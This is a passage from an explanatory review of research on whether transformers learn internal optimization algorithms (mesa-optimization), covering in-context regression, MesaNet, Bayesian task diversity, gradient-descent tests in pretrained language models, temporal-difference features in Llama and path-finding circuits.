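Each sequence records a changing system whose state is a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each step multiplies the state by a matrix W and adds a little random noise, and the transformer receives the whole state as input. In the partly observed version, the transformer receives only a few mixtures of the state's entries. In the nonlinear version, a small random neural network transforms the state before W multiplies it.

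The researchers' hypothesis was that the transformer turns each sequence into a training set. Every element is an input, and the element after it is the target. The network would then fit a matrix Φ by reducing

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²,

where sₜ is the element at step t, and use Φ to predict what comes next. In the 2019 terminology, L would be the mesa-objective.

Each sequence had its own W, so no network could reach the lowest loss by memorizing one matrix. The data therefore strongly rewarded inferring W from the sequence, even though nobody gave the network labeled examples or asked it to fit anything. This setup falls between direct training on regression and ordinary language modeling, where it is much less clear what a network would need to infer.

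#### Binding neighbors into pairs

To fit Φ, a layer needs both members of a pair in one token, so the hypothesis predicts that an early layer will copy each element into the token after it. In 7-layer softmax transformers, linear probes could decode the previous element almost perfectly from the first attention layer's output, but not earlier elements. The first layer also attended to the current and previous positions regardless of the data, which is consistent with the prediction.

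The partly observed systems were a harder test because one observation no longer determines the next, though several in a row can. If the hidden state has 12 entries and each observation shows 4 mixtures of them, a linear model needs at least three consecutive observations. On these tasks, the trained networks kept more of the past in each token. On nonlinear systems, a linear probe could also read the transformed state from features in early layers, which would allow later layers to fit a linear model to it.

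The same copying step is the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that researchers had already found in language models. An induction head finds earlier elements similar to the current one and predicts what followed them. The copying step is therefore compatible with both accounts, which differ in what the later layers do with the pairs.

#### Linear networks

To make the comparison as clear as possible, the researchers supplied the pairs ready-made and used only linear attention. A single layer trained on next-element prediction then performed one gradient step on L almost exactly. When the step started from a learned Φ instead of zero, it reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly. This is a strong result, but the setup omits the copying stage, and a single linear layer can do little else that would be useful here.

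The weights of a six-layer network were also very regular. When the researchers multiplied together the matrices inside each head, they found blocks close to multiples of the identity matrix. They replaced each block with its average value, which left 16 parameters per head instead of 3,200. The compressed network performed almost as well as the original, and so did a network that used the average of the original and compressed weights. This is causal evidence because they ran the network with the simplified weights.

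The compressed formula does not show which algorithm its 16 numbers implement. Von Oswald and colleagues concede that it is hard to interpret as optimization or to connect exactly to their theory. Their proposed algorithm for deep networks uses most layers to prepare the inputs so that a single gradient step at the end is enough. The preparation amounts to dividing by the spread of the inputs. Attention layers multiply and add, so they have to build up the quotient gradually. For example, to divide 1 by 0.5, one can add 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which approaches 2. The proposed algorithm does the same with matrices, adding roughly one term per layer and using momentum to converge faster.

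They looked for this algorithm with two linear probes. One was trained to read the next element of the sequence, and the other was trained to read the current input after the ideal preparation. Both became more accurate in later layers and with longer contexts. The first result would hold for almost any network that improves its prediction layer by layer. The second is more specific evidence, because a network has no obvious reason to represent the prepared inputs unless it is solving something like a least-squares problem. Neither result shows that the network's output depends on what the probe reads.

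#### Full transformers

The remaining experiments used standard 7-layer transformers with softmax. To see whether softmax mattered, the researchers replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the sequence elements had enough dimensions, this hardly affected the loss, except in the first layer, whose copying depends on softmax. The small effect counts against the induction-head account of these networks, because retrieving the most similar past element requires softmax to be strongly nonlinear. Retrieval also gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, unlike least squares.

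As context length grew, the error of the 3-layer and 7-layer networks fell in almost the same way as the error of the proposed algorithm run for 3 and 7 steps. The agreement is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the networks. For partly observed and nonlinear systems, however, they gave the algorithm the right number of past observations or the true nonlinear features, which the networks had to discover. The matching error curves also don't rule out the possibility that the networks use a different algorithm that improves at the same rate.

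A transfer test gave more distinctive evidence. The researchers took networks trained on these moving systems and gave them an ordinary regression problem as the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The error fell as the networks saw more pairs, although they had never trained on labeled examples. The networks also paired some tokens incorrectly. A first layer that binds all neighbors correctly pairs x₁ with y₁, but it also pairs y₁ with the unrelated x₂, which produces n − 1 false pairs for n examples. Least squares fitted to the same mixture of true and false pairs gave a similar error curve, in which additional examples initially made predictions worse. Researchers have seen this early worsening in language models too. Training a single separator token to go between the examples improved the results considerably.

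Few methods would have failed in this particular way, although many could have succeeded at the new task. The test was still fairly similar to training, since the matrices that generated the targets came from the same distribution.

### Putting the optimizer in by hand

If transformers use many layers to approximate least squares, a layer that solves the problem outright should help them. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. Each head finds the matrix that best maps all the keys so far to their values, with a penalty on large entries, and applies it to the query. In the earlier prompt that contained the pair (2, 4) twice, linear attention with a fixed factor of 1/5 predicted 9.6 instead of 6. The mesa-layer divides by the actual sum of squared inputs, which is 8, so it gets W = 16/8 = 2 and the right answer, apart from a small effect of the penalty.

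One mesa-layer outperformed six layers of linear attention on the fully observed linear systems. A two-layer network, with a softmax layer for copying and a mesa-layer for fitting, outperformed the 7-layer transformers on all three kinds of sequence. However, the mesa-layer had to process each sequence one step at a time during training, which makes poor use of modern hardware.

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues removed this bottleneck in *MesaNet* (2025; published at ICLR 2026). Their version finds the same kind of solution by conjugate gradient, a fast iterative method for systems of linear equations, and can process many positions in parallel. It can also gradually discard information from old text. They trained language models with up to a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and compared MesaNet with a transformer and several recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a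 fixed-size memory.

MesaNet predicted text better than the other purely recurrent models and about as well as the transformer on average. It did better than the transformer on roughly the first 500 tokens of a sequence and worse after that. At a billion parameters, it scored 41.8 percent on tests of recalling facts from the prompt, compared with 52.3 percent for the transformer. It scored higher than the transformer on word-scrambling puzzles with 100 worked examples (10.1 percent to 7.0), but lower on translation from examples.

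Solving an optimization problem for every head and token takes a lot of computation. The standard model took 30 solver steps per problem, although stopping early on easy problems cut the average to about 9 with no loss in performance. Training determined what these problems were. In nearly every layer, the problems for one or two heads became harder to solve as the text got longer, while those for the other heads stayed easy.

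The success of these layers is only weak evidence about ordinary transformers. On the linear sequences, least squares is close to the best possible method, so a layer that computes it would outperform the other networks whatever algorithm they used. Any network that improves with depth will also approach the performance of the best method. MesaNet shows that solving small regression problems is a useful way to process language, but a transformer could reach the same average performance in some other way. There is some reason to think it does, because its strengths differ from MesaNet's at the beginning and end of a text.

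MesaNet is also not a mesa-optimizer in the sense of the fifth question, because engineers supplied its optimization algorithm, as the designers of TreeQN supplied tree search. Von Oswald and colleagues relate the model to the 2019 concept because training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". In a transformer that learned gradient descent unaided, training would have discovered both the objective and the optimizer.

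### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that transformers learn something closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent, because a deep transformer reaches the least-squares answer in far fewer layers than plain gradient descent needs steps. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the loss, while second-order methods such as Newton's also use its curvature.

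Dividing 1 by 0.5 using only multiplication and addition illustrates the difference. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 changes a guess m to m + (1 − 0.5m). The Newton iteration changes it to 2m − 0.5m². Starting from a guess of 1, the two methods produce the following values.

| Step | Gradient descent | Newton iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
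| 4 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step, while Newton's iteration squares the relative error and so soon becomes much more accurate. For regression, the matrix version of Newton's iteration computes the inverse that least squares requires.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on 20-dimensional regression. They then trained a new linear output stage for each layer to read out the network's answer at that depth, and found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent matched that answer most closely. From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer made as much progress as three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

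Another experiment used inputs whose variance was a hundred times larger in half of the directions than in the others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these problems, while the transformer still performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method. The directions changed from prompt to prompt, so no correction stored in the weights could have worked for all of them.

This is good evidence against plain gradient descent, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. The network also progressed at a similar rate to BFGS, another method that uses curvature, and Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method. They prove that a transformer can carry out one Newton iteration per layer, with eight extra layers for setup and readout. Their trained network progressed about three times as fast with only 12 layers, so it cannot have been following that construction.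 *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that linear attention can perform a Newton step for matrix inversion in two layers, but this too proves only what transformers can do.

The gradient descent and Newton's method explanations are more similar than their names suggest. Each layer of GD++ reshapes inputs that earlier layers have already reshaped, so the corrections compound. Fu and colleagues note that later researchers found a variant of gradient descent that matches the speed of Newton's method. In the experiments from *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, the deep algorithm also approximates an inverse before taking its gradient step. Researchers still disagree about how quickly the networks improve that approximation, and comparing error curves is a poor way to settle the question when both methods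 converge to the same answer.

### Is it a standard algorithm at all?

Tests of precision pose a more serious challenge. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on regression problems with five unknowns and 20 noiseless examples. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding steps of gradient descent, consistent with Fu and colleagues' results. But 64 layers were hardly better than 32, and the squared error stopped falling at around 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent kept reducing the error to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, almost a million times lower.

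Liu and colleagues then made the hidden weights, and therefore the targets, ten times larger than in training. In gradient descent from zero, multiplying every target by ten also multiplies every prediction by ten, so the squared error grows by a factor of 100. The error of a trained 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of 10⁸. The researchers conclude that transformers are not performing standard numerical algorithms.

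They trace part of the problem to multiplication, which gradient descent needs and softmax attention can only approximate. They prove that a single softmax layer with one head cannot square its inputs exactly. Linear attention can multiply exactly, and when they trained it explicitly to perform gradient steps, using a special procedure to reduce training noise, it came close to the limit of numerical precision. This would explain why von Oswald and colleagues got their cleanest results from linear attention. A softmax network may well learn a procedure that behaves like gradient descent on familiar problems, but the resemblance breaks down outside the range it trained on. This limitation is important because the 2019 argument for caring about search rested on how networks behave in unfamiliar cases.

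*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* describes a 2024 study of adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a prompt chosen to cause large errors. Attacks that worked on one regression transformer transferred poorly to classical algorithms and to other transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. This suggests that the transformers were not all running the same algorithm, or a classical one, because networks that run the same algorithm should share its weaknesses.

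A transformer can also solve these problems without iterating. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) presents a small transformer that computes the least-squares answer to a simple regression problem directly, and calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), gives a similar construction for masked linear attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. Like the gradient-descent constructions, these show only that suitable weights exist. But they make a network's least-squares answer weaker evidence that it used an optimization algorithm to get there.

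### Bayesian averaging and the number of training tasks

A third account describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference: the network starts with a prior distribution over tasks and updates it using the examples. This account can be compatible with the other two. When the hidden weights come from a normal distribution, ridge regression is the optimal Bayesian method, and gradient descent and Newton's method are two ways to compute it. Akyürek and colleagues describe their finding about noise as a match to the optimal Bayesian prediction and do not claim to know how the network calculates it.

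The accounts predict different answers when training includes only a limited number of tasks. Suppose every training prompt used either W = 2 or W = −1. A Bayesian who knew this would average the two values, giving much more weight to the one that better fits the examples. For a new task with W = 3, this method would settle on 2 and answer 6 to the query 3. Ridge regression would approach the right answer, 9, as the examples accumulated.

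In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues used this difference to find out what a network has learned. They fixed the number of different weight lists in the training data, trained an 8-layer transformer on eight-dimensional problems with up to 16 noisy examples, and compared its predictions with those of both methods. In the standard setup, every network was trained on 128 million prompts, however many weight lists the prompts were drawn from.

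With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the Bayesian average over those tasks and did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it moved toward ridge regression. There was a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks made the network more like the Bayesian average below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it, where it could solve new tasks almost perfectly.

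The second result is surprising because averaging over the training tasks always gives the lowest possible training loss. Above the threshold, the network learned a method that was slightly worse on the base objective but far more general. The loss alone cannot explain this, so the inductive biases of training must have favored the general method.

Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that diverse tasks favor learned optimization because each task gets less training. This result is in the direction they predicted, although each task still appeared in several thousand prompts at the threshold. The threshold also rose slowly, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weights grows exponentially with dimension. Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights and so favors solutions that are simpler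 in a loose sense, lowered the threshold, as the 2019 argument about simplicity would suggest.

Other results fit less well. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) predicts that greater model capacity will encourage mesa-optimization. In these experiments, a small 4-layer network needed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² training tasks to learn the general method, and deeper or wider networks needed more, presumably because a larger network can store more tasks. The 2019 paper's formula also implies that extra training never reduces the best amount of internal search, but below the threshold number of tasks, extra training pushed the networks away from the general method.

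Treating ridge-like predictions as a sign of optimization is also a problem, because Raventós and colleagues compared predictions and did not study the mechanism. If anything, the Bayesian average is closer to the literal 2019 definition, since it scores stored candidates by how well they fit the examples. A network that computed the average that way would be doing a kind of search in the low-diversity case, where the 2019 argument implies search is least likely.

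In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the mechanism in a related task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of Markov chains, which move among ten states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. By disabling connections one at a time, they traced separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing. The memorizing circuit builds a summary of the sequence that identifies which known chain produced it, then retrieves that chain's probabilities.

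They found evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the network memorizes. Above it, the generalizing circuit forms before the memorizing one can, but the network may still switch to memorizing with enough training. Above the second, the network apparently cannot store the chains reliably and keeps generalizing indefinitely. The networks of Raventós and colleagues showed a similar reversal below their threshold, first approaching ridge regression and then moving away from it. Whether a researcher finds a general algorithm can therefore depend on when training stopped.

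The generalizing circuit in these networks was an induction head. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what came next, which is the optimal way to predict an unfamiliar chain. Task diversity produced a general procedure, as the 2019 argument would suggest, but that procedure does not improve a candidate solution step by step.

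## Tests of the gradient-descent account in pretrained language models

Small transformers trained on synthetic regression problems learn procedures that at least resemble known optimization methods, but their training practically required them to. Language models train on ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples in a prompt is a by-product. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended the gradient-descent account to such models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, arguing that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, so they were claiming that examples in a prompt affect a model in much the same way as a short round of extra training.

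### Rewriting attention as a weight update

The argument begins with algebra. Without softmax, an attention head adds up the tokens' values v, weighted by how well their keys k match the query q. Some of the tokens belong to the worked examples and the others to the question, so the sum splits in two:

output = (W₀ + ΔW)q, with W₀ = Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ over the question's tokens and ΔW = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ over the examples' tokens.

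Here vkᵀ is the matrix of products of each entry of v with each entry of k. The head acts as if the examples had added ΔW to its weights W₀. Gradient descent on a linear layer also changes the weights by a sum of this form, Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is a training input and eᵢ is an error signal scaled by the step size. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the values as "meta-gradients", which the model computes from the examples and applies to itself.

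The two sums have the same form, but ΔW is a useful gradient only if the values contain the right numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues chose a value matrix that returns prediction errors, so their layer reduces a loss. Dai and colleagues do not show that a language model's values are errors of any kind. Their rewriting works for any linear attention head, including one with random weights.

The case therefore depends on their experiments, which used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. They gave each model up to 32 examples in a prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples, taking one step per example in prompt order and changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. They then compared the two procedures in four ways. In the second and third rows below, a score of 1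 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

| Comparison | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, share that in-context learning also got right | 86% | 89% | None |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the question | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
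| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random attention |

The first row is less impressive given how accurate in-context learning was overall. On one sentiment task, the smaller model answered 92.7 percent of all questions correctly with examples in its prompt, and 91.8 percent of those that fine-tuning had corrected. Two unrelated methods could produce that overlap. The other scores are well above their baselines but far from 1, and random changes are an easy baseline to beat, because two procedures that both improve a model's answers will probably have more in common with each other than with random changes.

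Dai and colleagues also built a variant of attention by analogy with momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent by averaging over past steps. The variant raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. They count this as further support for the gradient-descent account, but note that the change makes attention favor recent text, which was already known to help language models.

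### The same measures on untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison and found flaws in the measures. To compare changes in attention output, Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output vector to length one before subtracting the output without examples. This leaves part of the original vector in both differences, which makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues calculate that two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original vector, would score 0.25, higher than either average in the table. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's score fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

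They also corrected the measure of attention within the question, so that it compares changes in attention rather than whole attention patterns. Then they applied both corrected measures to a model with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in its prompt. On attention output, the untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five tasks. On attention patterns, the trained model scored higher on three tasks, once by a wide margin (0.31 to 0.05), and slightly lower on two. Most of the similarity therefore seems to come from the architecture and the measurement method, so it cannot be evidence that the model learned an optimizer.

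Deutch and colleagues also point out that in-context learning and fine-tuning differ in how information flows. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In ordinary fine-tuning, a layer's gradient also depends on later layers, because the error travels backward from the output. It is not obvious how a forward pass could reproduce this dependence.

Deutch and colleagues' alternative, layer-causal gradient descent, gives each layer its own loss. It converts the layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, measures the error, and updates only that layer. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, and of changes in attention from 0.27 to 0.34. The scores are still low, and they acknowledge that the improvement may have irrelevant causes. Their criticism applies to the claim that a model imitates fine-tuning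 *of itself*. In the constructions for regression, the layers fit a small linear model to the examples, which doesn't require propagating errors backward through the network.

### What pretraining would have to produce

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two hypotheses that people had conflated. The first is that, for a given task, *some* transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so for any well-defined task. Hand-built constructions and networks trained on regression support the first hypothesis, but Shen and colleagues argue that they give little support to the second, because pretraining data does not consist of neat sequences of input-answer pairs from a single family of tasks.

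Shen and colleagues then checked whether real weights look like the ones in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In that construction, the key and query matrices keep the input part of a token and discard everything else. At the size of LLaMA-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in those matrices and about 75 percent of those in the value matrix would have to be zero. They counted the entries in LLaMA's matrices that fell below a small threshold and found far fewer than the construction requires.

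This rules out a literal copy of the construction but little more. An attention head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so one can mix the rows of one matrix and undo the mixing in the other without changing what the head computes. This can turn a sparse pair of matrices into a dense pair, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce the sparse one.

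Two of their other objections concern the construction's rigidity. The construction divides its step size by the number of examples, and it is unclear how fixed weights would adjust to prompts of different lengths. They also compared saved versions of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, from late in its training. The weights kept changing while the model's ability to learn from examples stayed about the same, so that ability cannot depend on one exact setting of the weights. However, many settings can implement the same algorithm, so this doesn't count against gradient descent in particular.

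### The order of the examples

Their most general argument does not depend on where in the network the gradient descent happens. If two procedures are equivalent, reordering the examples must change their results equally. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples before each step, so the order of the examples does not affect the result. Language models, however, are quite sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. In-context learning therefore cannot be full-batch gradient descent, whether on the whole model or on a small model inside it.

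This argument is valid against exact full-batch descent, but updates that use one example at a time do depend on order. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 2), which no single W in y = Wx can fit. Starting from W = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first pair moves W to 0.2 and the second moves it to 0.52. In the opposite order, W goes to 0.4 and then to 0.56. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on one example at a time, so the argument does not refute their version of the claim.

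Sensitivity to example order does not rule out a stack of gradient-like layers either. Suppose two layers of the regression construction process the same pairs, followed by the query 3, in a text-generating transformer, where tokens cannot draw on later ones. The first layer corrects the later example using both pairs, but the earlier one using only itself. After the second layer, the prediction is 2.82 in one order and 2.94 in the other. The layers are designed to perform batch gradient descent, and the result depends on order only because attention is restricted.

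Shen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tested stochastic gradient descent, which updates on a few examples at a time, and Adam, a popular variant with adaptive step sizes. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than with any of the fine-tuned models, and two other language models showed the same pattern. But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes through the eight examples and measured only every 20 passes, and their own curves show that repetition reduces the effect of order. The relevant comparison would be a single pass, since the model reads the prompt once.

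### LLaMA-7B against fine-tuning

The direct comparison covered four classification datasets with one, two, four or eight examples. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either all of LLaMA-7B or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested an inner model might be. They measured accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if the right label was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. They also compared the ten most likely tokens under each procedure, and the probabilities of the tokens that appeared on both lists.

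In-context learning was generally more accurate than fine-tuning and improved faster as examples were added. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached 42 percent accuracy on news topics and 49 percent on movie-review sentiment. With 512 examples, it reached 69 and 75 percent, comparable to in-context learning with only a few. The lists of likely tokens also differed more between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize a task from the examples and then rely on what it already knows, whereas fine-tuning on few examples tends to overfit.

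The overlap measures are less decisive than the accuracy gap. When Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and stopping times, most pairs also had little overlap. Since gradient descent runs usually fail to match each other on this test, low overlap cannot show that in-context learning is something other than gradient descent. Shen and colleagues also could not search every possible inner model, and they concede that equivalence for every task may be too strong a hypothesis. They conclude that the equivalence remains open. The experiments give good reason to reject the idea that a prompt works like ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA, but they provide less evidence about whether a small model is fitted inside the forward pass.

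### Induction heads

Induction heads could explain at least some in-context learning more simply, without any optimization. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head predicts B. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describe the same two steps. First, a component that *Birth of a Transformer* calls a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of B also records that A came before it. Then, in the second layer, the induction head at the new A attends to the position with that record and copies B to the output. The 2025 paper explains that this takes two layers because B and the second A initially have no information in common, so attention from the second A cannot locate B.

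The gradient-descent account requires the same copying step, which von Oswald and colleagues call the second crucial mechanism for in-context learning. Finding a previous-token head in a language model therefore favors neither account.

The later layers are also similar, since both kinds of head compare the query with earlier inputs and return a weighted combination of what followed them. An induction head puts most of the weight on close matches and copies the answer. A gradient step uses prediction errors and can extrapolate. Given (1, 2) and (2, 4), for example, it can answer 6 for an input of 3, even though 6 appears nowhere in the prompt. Regression can therefore separate the two mechanisms. Text classification separates them less well, because the right label usually appears in the prompt already and copying it from a similar example is enough. Dai et al. and Shen et al. both relied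 on classification.

### Weight changes that exist for any network

More recent theoretical work returns to the idea that a prompt changes a model's effective weights, this time without removing softmax. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron whose first weight matrix is W. Suppose the attention layer outputs a without the context and a + δ with it. The perceptron then computes W(a + δ). It would compute the same thing from a alone if its weights changed by

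ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This matrix has rank one (it is a single column multiplied by a single row), and it is the smallest change that produces the match. Suppose W, a and δ are single numbers, with W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 2. The context raises the result from 6 to 12, and changing W from 3 to 6 would do the same. But the required change depends on the query. For a query with a = 1 and δ = 2, W would have to become 9. Ordinary training, by contrast, has to find one set of weights that serves every query.

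Adding context one token at a time gives a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form follows from algebra. Any change G to a weight W is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −GW, because the slope of that loss is −G and moving against the slope adds G. For example, changing W from 3 to 6 is a gradient step on the loss −3W. A change that ruined the network's predictions would also be a gradient step on a suitable loss.

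The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones before training, and for recurrent networks as well as transformers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to every position and layer, and to the normalization steps used in practice. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended it to current architectures and tested it on the language models Gemma 3 and Falcon. In one test, which used a prompt for a Mars weather forecast, the altered Gemma model produced the same tokens without the prompt as the original did with it, provided the researchers used full numerical precision and recalculated the weights for every token.

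That prompt contains no worked examples, so the model has nothing to fit. To calculate the new weights, the researchers first had to run the original model with the prompt and record its activations. The weights reproduce the answer but do not show how the model reached it. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would work, that changing the last layer alone could in theory reproduce the effect of the whole prompt, and that none of this implies that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

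An identity of this kind is weak evidence for a mesa-optimizer because it holds whatever the network has learned, even if the network ignores the content of the examples in its prompt. A claim about a learned algorithm, by contrast, predicts something that training might not have produced, such as value matrices that return errors or updates that reduce the same loss across many queries.

Dherin and colleagues ran one test of this sort on a transformer trained on linear regression. The implicit weight changes reduced the error about as quickly as actual fine-tuning and pointed in similar directions, which would not be expected of random weights. But no one has yet shown the same for a language model.

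### Learning from reward in Llama

The best evidence for a specific learning algorithm in a language model concerns reinforcement learning rather than regression. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B on tasks where it had to learn from rewards described in its prompt. They looked for signs of temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each action and corrects the estimates after each step. The correction depends on an error,

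δ = r + γ·max Q(next state) − Q(current action),

where r is the immediate reward, Q is the estimated value and γ discounts the future. Suppose an action has an estimated value of 5. It brings no reward but leads to a state whose best action is worth 8. With γ = 0.9, the error is 7.2 − 5 = 2.2, so the estimate should rise.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right twice, and only the second choice brought a reward. It often learned the best route within 30 attempts, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. A temporal-difference model that included future rewards predicted Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards, and far better than a model that repeated past actions.

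The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express Llama's activations as combinations of a few active features. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error and jumped when rewards changed unexpectedly. Setting this feature to zero made Llama perform worse and act less like the learning model. Forcing it to a negative value weakened the traces of both temporal-difference errors and action values in later layers.

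Two further tasks gave similar results. In the first, Llama predicted the moves of agents learning to cross a grid, and its predictions were less accurate when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones. Removing four error-like features also reduced its accuracy. In the second, the input was a random walk among 15 linked points, with no rewards. Llama's features matched a temporal-difference error (a correlation of up to 0.60) much better than they matched simple surprise at the next point (0.18). Removing the best-matching feature cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent.

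Unlike the weight-change identities, these results could easily have come out otherwise, since nobody had trained Llama specifically to do temporal-difference learning. The interventions show that the features affect Llama's behavior, but not that it carries out the whole algorithm. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers had picked the best match from many features. As a control, they removed the feature with the lowest correlation, which might have little effect on anything Llama does.

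The action values would be the more important finding in a search for a mesa-optimizer, since the model could rank its options by them. Demircan and colleagues did not test whether raising the value of a rejected action would make Llama choose it. They also do not know which components compute the errors, and they ask whether induction heads could do so.

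## Transformers trained to find paths in graphs and mazes

The most direct way to look for search in a network is to train it on a problem that seems to need search. Path-finding is a good choice because it has well-known correct algorithms that researchers can compare with the network's internal steps. A program can also generate as many problems as training requires and remove patterns that would let the network succeed by guessing.

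### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the most detailed account of such a network in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024). They trained a transformer on trees of 16 nodes, in which each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the tree's edges in random order, followed by a goal, which is always a leaf (a node with no children), and then the root. The network must write the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass, without writing any intermediate reasoning. It therefore has to work out within a single pass which branch leads to the goal. The network had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

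The network works up from the goal because each node has only one parent, whereas a search down from the root would have to explore many branches. Suppose the edges are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 4→6 and 4→7, and the network is at node 1 with 7 as its goal. The first layer copies each parent's name to the position of its child, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the final position, where the network makes its prediction. In the following layers, what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads find the edge that ends in the latest node and copy that node's parent, going from 7 to 4 and then to 2.

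| Layer | Operation at the final position | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal | 7 |
| 2 | Finds 4→7 and copies 4 | 7, 4 |
| 3 | Finds 2→4 and copies 2 | 7, 4, 2 |
| 4 | Finds 1→2 and copies 1 | 7, 4, 2, 1 |

The chain has now reached the current node, so the correct next step is node 2, which comes just before it in the chain. A deduction head is an induction head in reverse, because it copies what came before a match instead of what came after.

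Linear probes support the account of the first layer. A probe's score for decoding a whole edge from the child's position rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 (a perfect score) after it. To test the climbing, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the two outputs should represent the same thing if the hypothesis is right. For example, the head in layer 3 should write the node two edges above the goal, so they used another tree with the same node in that position. The network kept close to 100 percent of its performance on paths of up to five edges, the most that five layers of climbing can cover.

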